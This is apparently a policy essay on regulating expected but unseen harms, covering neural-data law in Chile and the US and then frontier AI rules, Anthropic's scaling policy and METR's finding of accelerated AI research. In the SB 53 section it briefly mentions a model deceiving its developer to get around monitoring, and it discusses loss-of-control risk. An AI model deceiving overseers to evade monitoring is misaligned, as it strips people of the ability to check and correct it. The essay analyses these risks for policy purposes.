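A brain-computer interface turns brain signals into commands for a machine. If the interface is implanted, a surgeon places electrodes in or on the brain, and software learns which signals occur when the patient tries to move a hand or say a word. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink has more than 30 trial participants. In late 2026 American regulators let the company begin the kind of trial that could support an application for approval, but it is not yet allowed to sell the implant. Other companies and universities have run similar trials, and probably a few hundred people at most have taken part worldwide.

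The implant that reached 78 words a minute in 2023 got about a quarter of the words wrong. A year later, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported 97.5% accuracy for a man paralysed by motor neurone disease, at about 32 words a minute in conversation. He later averaged about 56 words a minute at home. In 2021, a paralysed man typed 90 characters a minute by imagining writing by hand. All these patients were trying to speak or write, and the electrodes picked up the brain's commands to their muscles.

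Consumer headsets use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Each sensor picks up the combined signals of a huge number of cells, which is enough to estimate whether someone is drowsy but not to decode sentences. Emotiv, a company in San Francisco, advertises that its headset can detect stress, relaxation and excitement. Huxiu reports that companies have also sold headbands for monitoring workers' attention and students' concentration.

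Devices that stimulate the nervous system are much more common. Surgeons have fitted more than a million cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, and well over 100,000 people have had deep-brain stimulation, mostly for Parkinson's disease. The evidence that stimulation improves healthy minds is far weaker. Some people pass a weak current through their heads at home, hoping to think better. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, cite warnings that the current spreads beyond its target, that improving one ability may impair another, and that the effects vary widely between people.

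Nobody can yet read a person's thoughts at will or store a memory outside the brain, though researchers have gone further with mice. Huxiu describes how the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his team recorded which brain cells fired when mice saw moving stripes, then switched off the screen and activated the same cells with lasers. The mice licked a water spout exactly as they had when the stripes were on the screen. Yuste expects this to become possible in people, but the method requires altering brain cells to respond to light, which no headset can do.

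### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv ruling

In October 2020 five Chilean senators, including Guido Girardi, proposed changing the constitution to protect the mind. Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* reproduces their reasons. Neuralink had recently shown an implant recording from a pig's brain, and Musk had spoken of storing memories and raising human intelligence. The senators feared that others could enter and control people's minds, and pointed out that the law holds people responsible because it assumes they act freely. They drew on Yuste's proposal for five "neurorights": mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental enhancement and protection from biased algorithms.

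Chile's Congress approved an amendment in 2021 with no votes against it, but left out the five rights. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) gives the difficulty of defining words such as "mind" as one reason. The final text (Diario Oficial, 2021) requires science and technology to respect physical and mental integrity. It also requires lawmakers to regulate the use of both on people and to give special protection to brain activity and information from it.

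Girardi then bought an Emotiv headset to test the amendment, the news site Context reports. He chose the free licence, under which the company stored his recordings in its cloud but did not let him export them. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms, that he could withdraw his consent, and that the data-protection law did not cover the recordings it kept for research, because they were anonymous statistics. A lower court ruled for the company.

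The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) overturned that decision. It held that a customer who accepts terms of sale has not by doing so agreed to take part in research, which in Chile requires separate consent for a stated purpose. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's recordings and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset. The judges also thought officials should assess such devices before anyone sells them. Girardi had asked the court to stop sales until Emotiv changed its privacy policy, but the judges did not order this.

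The ruling has changed little beyond Girardi's case. In 2024 the health agency concluded that the headset was not a medical device because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, so it fell outside the agency's normal powers. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that no regulator clearly oversees the scores and profiles that companies calculate from brain signals. A bill to implement the amendment has passed the Senate, but a committee of the lower house was still hearing experts in April 2026.

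### American laws on neural data

US health-privacy law covers brain recordings made by a hospital, but usually not those made by a consumer device. States began to fill this gap in 2024, mainly because lawmakers feared that companies would collect and sell the data from these devices. Most states added neural data to the types of sensitive data that an existing law protected. The first four laws differ in what they cover.

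| State | Passed | What a company must do | Data covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2024 | Get consent before using the data | Signals from the brain and other nerves, if the company uses or intends to use them to identify someone |
| California | 2024 | Let people limit some uses of the data | Signals from the brain and other nerves |
| Montana | 2025 | Get consent to collect the data, and again to share it | Signals from the brain and other nerves, but not physical effects such as widened pupils |
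| Connecticut | 2025 | Get consent before using the data | Signals from the brain and spinal cord only |

A company that scores its users' attention, but does not use the signals to identify them, could argue that Colorado's law does not apply.

Early signs suggest that privacy law has had little effect on the neurotechnology industry. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, studied 16 companies in six member states. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste co-founded, noted that the companies had dealt with medical-device regulators but that almost none reported contact with data-protection authorities (LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*).

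Three Democratic US senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025 because they feared that companies could use neural data to manipulate people. The bill would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, to spend a year studying the risks and gaps in the law and then recommend rules, but it would not give consumers new rights. The study would also cover eye movements, heart rate and other data that can reveal a mental state. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that, for now, the FTC must rely mostly on its general power to pursue unfair or deceptive practices case by case. The bill would produce evidence without restricting any useful device, but companies could keep selling neural recordings in the meantime.

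### The UNESCO recommendation

According to *From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy* (Debnath, 2026), UNESCO's member states adopted the first global agreement on the ethics of neurotechnology, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, on 11 November 2025. In it, UNESCO asks governments to require explicit consent and to protect neural data and other bodily data that can reveal mental states. It also advises against non-medical use by children and warns employers not to use the technology to monitor productivity. UNESCO was preparing for a time when brain sensors are common in offices, schools and homes.

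The recommendation is not binding, so its effect depends on what each government does. It has changed little so far, though related work continues. The British data-protection regulator plans to consult on guidance for neural data in early 2027, and a UN report in October 2026 called for limits on neurotechnology.

### The case for acting early

Once a brain recording leaks, nobody can make it private again or replace it as they would a leaked password. Recordings may also reveal more as software improves. A headset recording that shows only drowsiness today might later show signs of a disease. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues compare brain recordings to tissue samples that hospitals stored before anyone could identify a donor from the tissue alone. If a government waits to limit collection, it cannot retrieve copies that companies have already sold, whereas it can later lift a limit that proves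 needless.

Supporters also want rules before companies come to depend on selling brain data. A Neurorights Foundation survey of 30 consumer companies, described by Huxiu, found that all but one had unrestricted access to users' brain data, two-thirds could share it with others, and two were already selling it. Early rules can also become hard to remove, but a requirement to ask for consent and delete data on request would do little harm if it remained after it was no longer needed.

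### Did Chile need a new right?

Belisario and colleagues consider Chile's amendment redundant, because the constitution already protected privacy and mental integrity. They compare this to the right to life, which does not change when someone invents a new weapon. The Emotiv ruling largely supports them. The judges cited the amendment, but they relied on a 2006 law on research consent to answer Emotiv's claim about anonymous statistics. The amendment was also in force when the lower court rejected Girardi's case, so it did not settle the matter by itself.

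It could still matter outside research, for example if an employer bought attention scores. The objection is also weaker in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law that new state rules could duplicate.

### Which data should the rules cover?

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the legal scholar Solove (2026) argues that many state definitions of neural data are too narrow because they leave out nerves beyond the brain and spinal cord. Meta already sells a wristband that reads signals at the wrist to control its smart glasses. Solove also objects, more broadly, that companies can infer a great deal about the mind from data that does not come from nerves. A person's messages and searches probably reveal more about their politics than any headset can, so a law limited to neural data protects only a small part of mental privacy.

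In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026), José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief on Girardi's side, instead proposes regulating how neurodata is used. He thinks this would protect people without holding up basic research, which now has to cope with definitions that vary by state. A ban on using mental-state data to dismiss workers, for instance, would apply whether the data came from a headset or a webcam. But a rule about use would not prevent leaks, so companies would still need limits on how much data they store and for how long.

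### Could the rules hold back medicine?

The danger to patients comes mainly from Chile's unfinished bill. Belisario and colleagues report criticism that the bill would forbid brain-computer interfaces for patients who cannot consent, some of whom may have no other way to communicate. The bill defines neurotechnology so broadly that it might also cover deep-brain stimulation and brain monitoring during surgery. Doctors treating a stroke often cannot wait for consent.

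These are serious faults, but lawmakers could correct them without abandoning the bill. Chile's research law already lets a legal representative consent for someone who can't, and the bill could do the same and also exempt emergencies. The American laws deal with data rather than treatment, so they pose much less danger to patients.

### How close is mind-reading?

Recent experiments show that researchers can decode some private speech, but only from people who have implants or cooperate for many hours. In 2025 Erin Kunz, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University asked four people with paralysis to imagine saying sentences without trying to move their mouths. Using a 125,000-word vocabulary, the team's software decoded up to 74% of the words correctly. At that accuracy, a ten-word sentence would be entirely correct about 5% of the time if errors were independent, compared with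 78% at the accuracy Card's team achieved for attempted speech.

The implants also picked up some numbers that participants were silently counting, although nobody had asked them to imagine speaking. When the researchers asked open questions, such as one about a participant's favourite food, the output was mostly nonsense. They also tested a safeguard that started decoding only after the user imagined a password, which the software recognised more than 98% of the time. A rule requiring such a safeguard would be easy to introduce now, while so few people have implants.

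Decoding is much harder without surgery. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas recovered the gist of stories that people heard or imagined, but each participant had first spent 16 hours listening to stories in a hospital-style brain scanner. The method failed when the researchers used software trained on somebody else, or when participants deliberately thought about something else. None of the participants had an implant, though Antonopoulos links to this work as evidence that implants are becoming able to read thoughts. Critics are right that such claims are exaggerated, and these experiments provide no evidence that a consumer headset could secretly read a wearer's thoughts.

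Even an inaccurate device can do harm if people trust it. Huxiu reports that police in Dubai obtained a confession with a headset test that looks for a spike in brain activity when a suspect recognises a detail of the crime. Suppose such a test detects 90% of guilty people and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. If police test 200 people, one of them guilty, they can expect to flag about ten innocent people, and anyone they flag has only an 8% chance of being guilty. The UN's October report warned that recordings from gaming headsets could one day become evidence in court (dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026)). Courts could refuse such evidence until independent tests have measured its error rate, which would protect defendants whether or not mind-reading ever works.

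## How do decisions about frontier AI treat harm that is expected but not yet seen?

American states could protect brain data early because consent rules cost companies little. Limits on the most capable AI models could cost far more, and a mistake in either direction could do far more damage. So far, lawmakers have mostly required AI companies to publish plans for dangers that have not yet appeared, and have let them decide when a danger is close enough to act on. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that one was close enough, based on what it expected from its future models.

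### California's veto

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophes that no AI model had yet caused. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ calculations, a number no developer was then known to have reached. The developer of such a model would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

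Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to regulating models based on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it would apply strict standards to a large model's simplest uses, without taking into account whether a system made important decisions or handled sensitive data.

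Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide to danger, but the largest general-purpose models in 2024 were also the most capable, so this was a better reason to extend the bill than to reject it. His complaint about uses makes sense for software that screens job applicants, where the harm depends on the task, but less so for catastrophes, because somebody who wanted help with a biological weapon could ask an ordinary chatbot.

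### Evidence other than observed harm

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three scholars, among them the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise the state on AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) followed in June 2025. It took no position on any bill but argued that, besides observed harm, officials should use evidence from modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Medical regulators can insist on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is too young for officials to demand similar proof.

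Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a nuclear weapon, whose destructive power people can predict without watching it explode. The comparison makes AI forecasting seem more reliable than it is, because physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions and nobody has a comparable theory of what a larger AI model will be able to do. Bommasani and colleagues also draw on the early internet, consumer products and energy policy, where early choices proved hard to reverse or companies held evidence that the public lacked. The lessons may depend on which cases are chosen, and someone who started from irradiated food might draw a different one.

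These problems affected their main recommendations less, because the recommendations would produce more evidence whichever forecast is right. They wanted companies to disclose more about how they test and secure their models, and governments to protect whistleblowers, support outside evaluators and collect reports of harm after release. California chose this approach.

### The state laws

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Companies have duties under the law before any such incident occurs. A company must publish a framework that explains how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it will do about that risk. It must also publish a report with each new frontier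 model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses only internally.

Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident can be reportable even if no one is injured. For example, a company must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and makes a catastrophe more likely.

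New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

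These laws are much weaker than SB 1047. Under SB 53, a company can set its own thresholds, decide that a model is safe enough and release it without permission. The state can fine it for breaking its own framework or misleading the public, but only up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties. The law makes it harder for a company to hide a danger, but does little to stop one that openly accepts a high risk. The Illinois audits should help, since an outsider can at least check whether the company follows its own plan.

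### Size as a stand-in for potential impact

Nobody can measure a model's future impact directly, so each law uses a substitute.

| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Main duties before any harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ training calculations and $100 million in training costs | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, California | Over 10²⁶ training calculations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published framework, model reports, incident reports |
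| RAISE Act, New York | A frontier model and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Published framework, incident reports |
| AI Act, European Union | Over 10²⁵ training calculations | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports |

Before training a model, a developer can estimate how many calculations it will take, so regulators can apply a rule based on that number before anyone knows what the model can do. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ calculations or learning that it will pass them. Passing this threshold creates only a presumption of "systemic risk". The developer can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list of models with this risk because of its abilities or number of users.

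Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is below California's threshold, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below Europe's as well. Such a threshold also leaves out computing power used after training. Bommasani and colleagues advised governments to be ready to replace the measure itself as well as the number. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

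The $500 million revenue test is mainly meant to spare small firms the paperwork. Revenue is a worse guide to danger than computing power, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train the world's most capable model and still fall below the threshold.

The European rules for these large models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone other parts of the AI Act. Most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved to August 2028. The delay lets companies wait for technical standards that were not ready. Europe is therefore enforcing its rules on largely unseen dangers before its rules on harms that people already experience.

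### How a capability threshold works

The frameworks that these laws require companies to publish usually contain capability thresholds, levels of ability which, once a model reaches them or the company expects it to, trigger set safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in 2023. The process has four steps:

1. Test. The company checks whether a model has a dangerous ability. In a 2025 trial, for example, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those without AI help scored 25% on average, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.
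2. Margin. Tests can miss abilities, and models improve between tests, so the company sets its alarm below the level it really fears.
3. Trigger. The company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or whether it can no longer rule this out.
4. Safeguard. The company adds protections matched to the danger, such as filters that block certain answers and stronger defences against theft.

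Anthropic originally set a sixfold margin between the warning threshold and the feared level, measured in computing power and adjusted for better methods, and planned to test at every fourfold increase. A model just below the threshold in one test could therefore reach at most two-thirds of the feared level before the next. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

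Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to release a model if it was far from a capability threshold or if the matching safeguards were in place. In the policy's first real test, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, so it added the safeguards. Anthropic acted on an expected harm, and the drawbacks were modest, with some answers blocked and extra security needed.

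Stopping development would be far more expensive, and Anthropic has retreated on this. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone. It reasoned that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

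That is a real problem, and rivals create the same one for any government that considers waiting. But it leaves the fourth step much weaker. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if all its strongest competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot. In a close race with careless rivals, it does not have to stop after crossing a threshold.

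### Anthropic's decision of November 2026

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner and leave less time to prepare. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically.

To count acceleration as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

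Twice the rate means two years of progress in one year. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

On 10 November, in an amendment to the documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened, and on 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. It based the next day's decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything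 it had observed in current models.

A good reason to take expectations into account is that test scores reflect how quickly research was moving when the company built its existing models. By the time the scores show a doubling, the faster research has been under way for months. But expectations are harder to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A company about to sell shares might also benefit from a reputation for rapid progress, although it faces legal penalties for misleading investors.

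The practical consequences are unclear, and Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. The policy's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble, and tougher tests of whether Claude has harmful tendencies. Some stronger duties, such as mandatory outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, apply to a "highly capable" model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said that it expects the pace, but has not said that it has such a model.

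Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends the opposite order for public bodies, in which they agree on "if-then" triggers in advance so that stricter controls start automatically when a given ability or pattern of incidents appears. Nobody has tested this proposal, but it would let public bodies work out what a threshold means before they reach it.

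### METR's assessment

Five days before Anthropic's announcement, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the results of its investigation inside the company. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies let it use their models for free. Its staff interviewed employees and studied internal data for about 11 weeks.

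METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Speed-up on an index of Anthropic's test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
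| Range under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Speed-up when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

If the confidence interval accurately reflects the probabilities, there is about a 40% chance that the true speed-up on the index is at least 2. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

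The 80% is a guess that METR called substantially uncertain. Progress can accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, but linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

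Secrecy is the largest limit on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers say that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even for those who saw it, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has an opinion from outsiders with unusual access but cannot check their reasoning.

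METR's earlier work is a reason to take that opinion seriously. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small and poorly framed staff survey, and for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, Anthropic announced that it expected this to happen. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, the researchers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, the figures in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

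No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Keeping better records and studying security are worthwhile at either speed, so Anthropic could reasonably have begun the planned safeguards in the summer without determining whether the speed had reached 2. The exact figure would matter much more if reaching 2 meant halting development. It may become harder to determine, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

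### What a doubling would imply

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also argues that a doubling means AI is helping researchers by far more than a factor of two.

Anthropic's example shows why. If computing power still only triples in a year, an 81-fold increase requires training methods to become 27 times as efficient instead of 3 times. Researchers would have to make three years of normal progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). They also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery without more experiments takes nine times (3²) as much labour.

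Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about 12 times. Extending this trend would lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and both of its main inputs are weak, because the model behind it is very simple and people have previously overestimated how much AI speeds up their own work.

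Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR report's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. A doubling in speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the view that such shortages would prevent any speed-up. Shortages could still appear later, when AI has multiplied the number of ideas to test but not the machines to test them on.

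Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The case for continuing acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

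### Proposals to slow the pace

In 2026, several people proposed that governments should control how quickly companies improve their models. The proposals differ greatly in what a regulator would need to observe.

The AI Futures Project's proposals, on which Li Gan's model is based, would allow up to a year of delay in the later stages of development. To apply such a delay, a regulator would have to know which stage each company had reached, including with unreleased models, and how far behind its rivals were. The regulator would also need an estimate of the danger at each stage, which no test can provide directly.

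*The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) summarises a plan that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in the summer. The plan relies on more ordinary measurements. Outside testers would examine every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated research. The government could block a release and fine a company in proportion to its revenue. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that companies submit models to an industry-funded body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist, objects that the companies are designing their own regulator.

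Testing models before release would suit the risk of biological weapons, because outsiders cannot misuse a model until they have access to it. It would be a poor way to monitor automated AI research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. A regulator who waited for the release would see research speed up months late. The regulator would do better to require regular reports on computing power, internal test scores and the share of research that AI performs, which are similar to the data METR studied.

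On 12 September Amodei went further and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR's researchers were inside Anthropic at the time, measuring progress at about twice the earlier speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share documents to mean that it will let evaluators work inside it but will slow down only if the industry does so together. This fits Anthropic's view of competition, but it also means that the proposal depends on governments, because a company that expects to lose its business by slowing down cannot enforce a slower pace.

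### How much evidence should policymakers demand?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are well-known critics of policies built on forecasts like these. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They consider estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no comparable past events or theory on which to base them. They would rather make society resilient through better cyber-defences, pandemic preparation and incident reporting, which help against many threats, whether or not AI causes them. They warn that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

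Recent events support part of this. Xavier lists harms that AI already causes, including fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images. Ordinary policing and better defences can reduce these. Görgen describes a US executive order of June 2026 that took a frontier model off the world market without a vote in any legislature. Narayanan and Kapoor feared this kind of unchecked power. Greenblatt's missed prediction is further evidence that forecasts are unreliable.

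But he expected too little, and distrust of forecasts is no reason to assume slow progress. The acceleration at Anthropic also counts against the argument about adoption, because an AI company can use its own models immediately. Dangers that begin inside an AI laboratory can arise before hospitals and factories adopt the technology. Resilience is still valuable, though it would help less against a sudden loss of control than against a wave of fraud.

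In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the AI safety researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticise the demand for strong evidence before regulating AI. They point out that companies choose what to disclose, and that researchers find it easier to document familiar, measurable harms than new or diffuse ones, so a high standard of proof favours inaction on the least familiar risks. Tobacco and oil companies used the same demand to delay regulation. Casper and his colleagues propose that governments first adopt rules that bring evidence to light, such as model registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

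Anthropic's redactions fit this argument closely. The company decides who may see the best evidence about AI-accelerated research, and it took an outside reviewer to find that the August report understated the acceleration. But three states passed laws before there was any proof of catastrophe, so demands for evidence have not prevented all action. They do seem to have weakened it, since those laws require disclosure, while SB 1047 would have restricted releases.

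The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that preparation should start before anyone is certain, because certainty may come too late. In their view, AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, bringing new weapons, extreme concentrations of power and questions about the rights of digital minds in quick succession. Governments could leave some of these problems to later, more capable AI advisers, but they would need to address others beforehand because early decisions would be hard to undo.

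The November 2026 findings make their scenario more likely than it looked when they wrote, but do not confirm it. The shortage of computing power that Davidson describes could still slow the process, and faster software research would not by itself speed up clinical trials or factory construction. The insurance comparison works best for cheap preparation. A homeowner pays a small premium against a known kind of loss, whereas a long halt to AI development would be a very large premium and would delay medicines and other benefits whose value is also uncertain.

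Bommasani and colleagues propose adopting policies that produce evidence now and deciding on stricter ones later. This is the approach on which these writers come closest to agreeing. Narayanan and Bommasani both helped write a 2025 article in *Science* that made a similar case, and Casper's group recommends many of the same measures. The approach avoids both halves of the evidence dilemma, as long as the evidence arrives in time and somebody can act on it.

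Both conditions are in doubt. METR's investigation produced more useful information about automated research than any law had, but Anthropic volunteered for it and controlled what the public could read. California receives summaries of the risks from internal models, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a company to slow down if a summary is alarming. A legislature could fix both problems without predicting when the danger will arrive, by giving a regulator access to unredacted evidence like METR's and specifying in advance which findings would let it delay a model, for how long, and what would end the delay.
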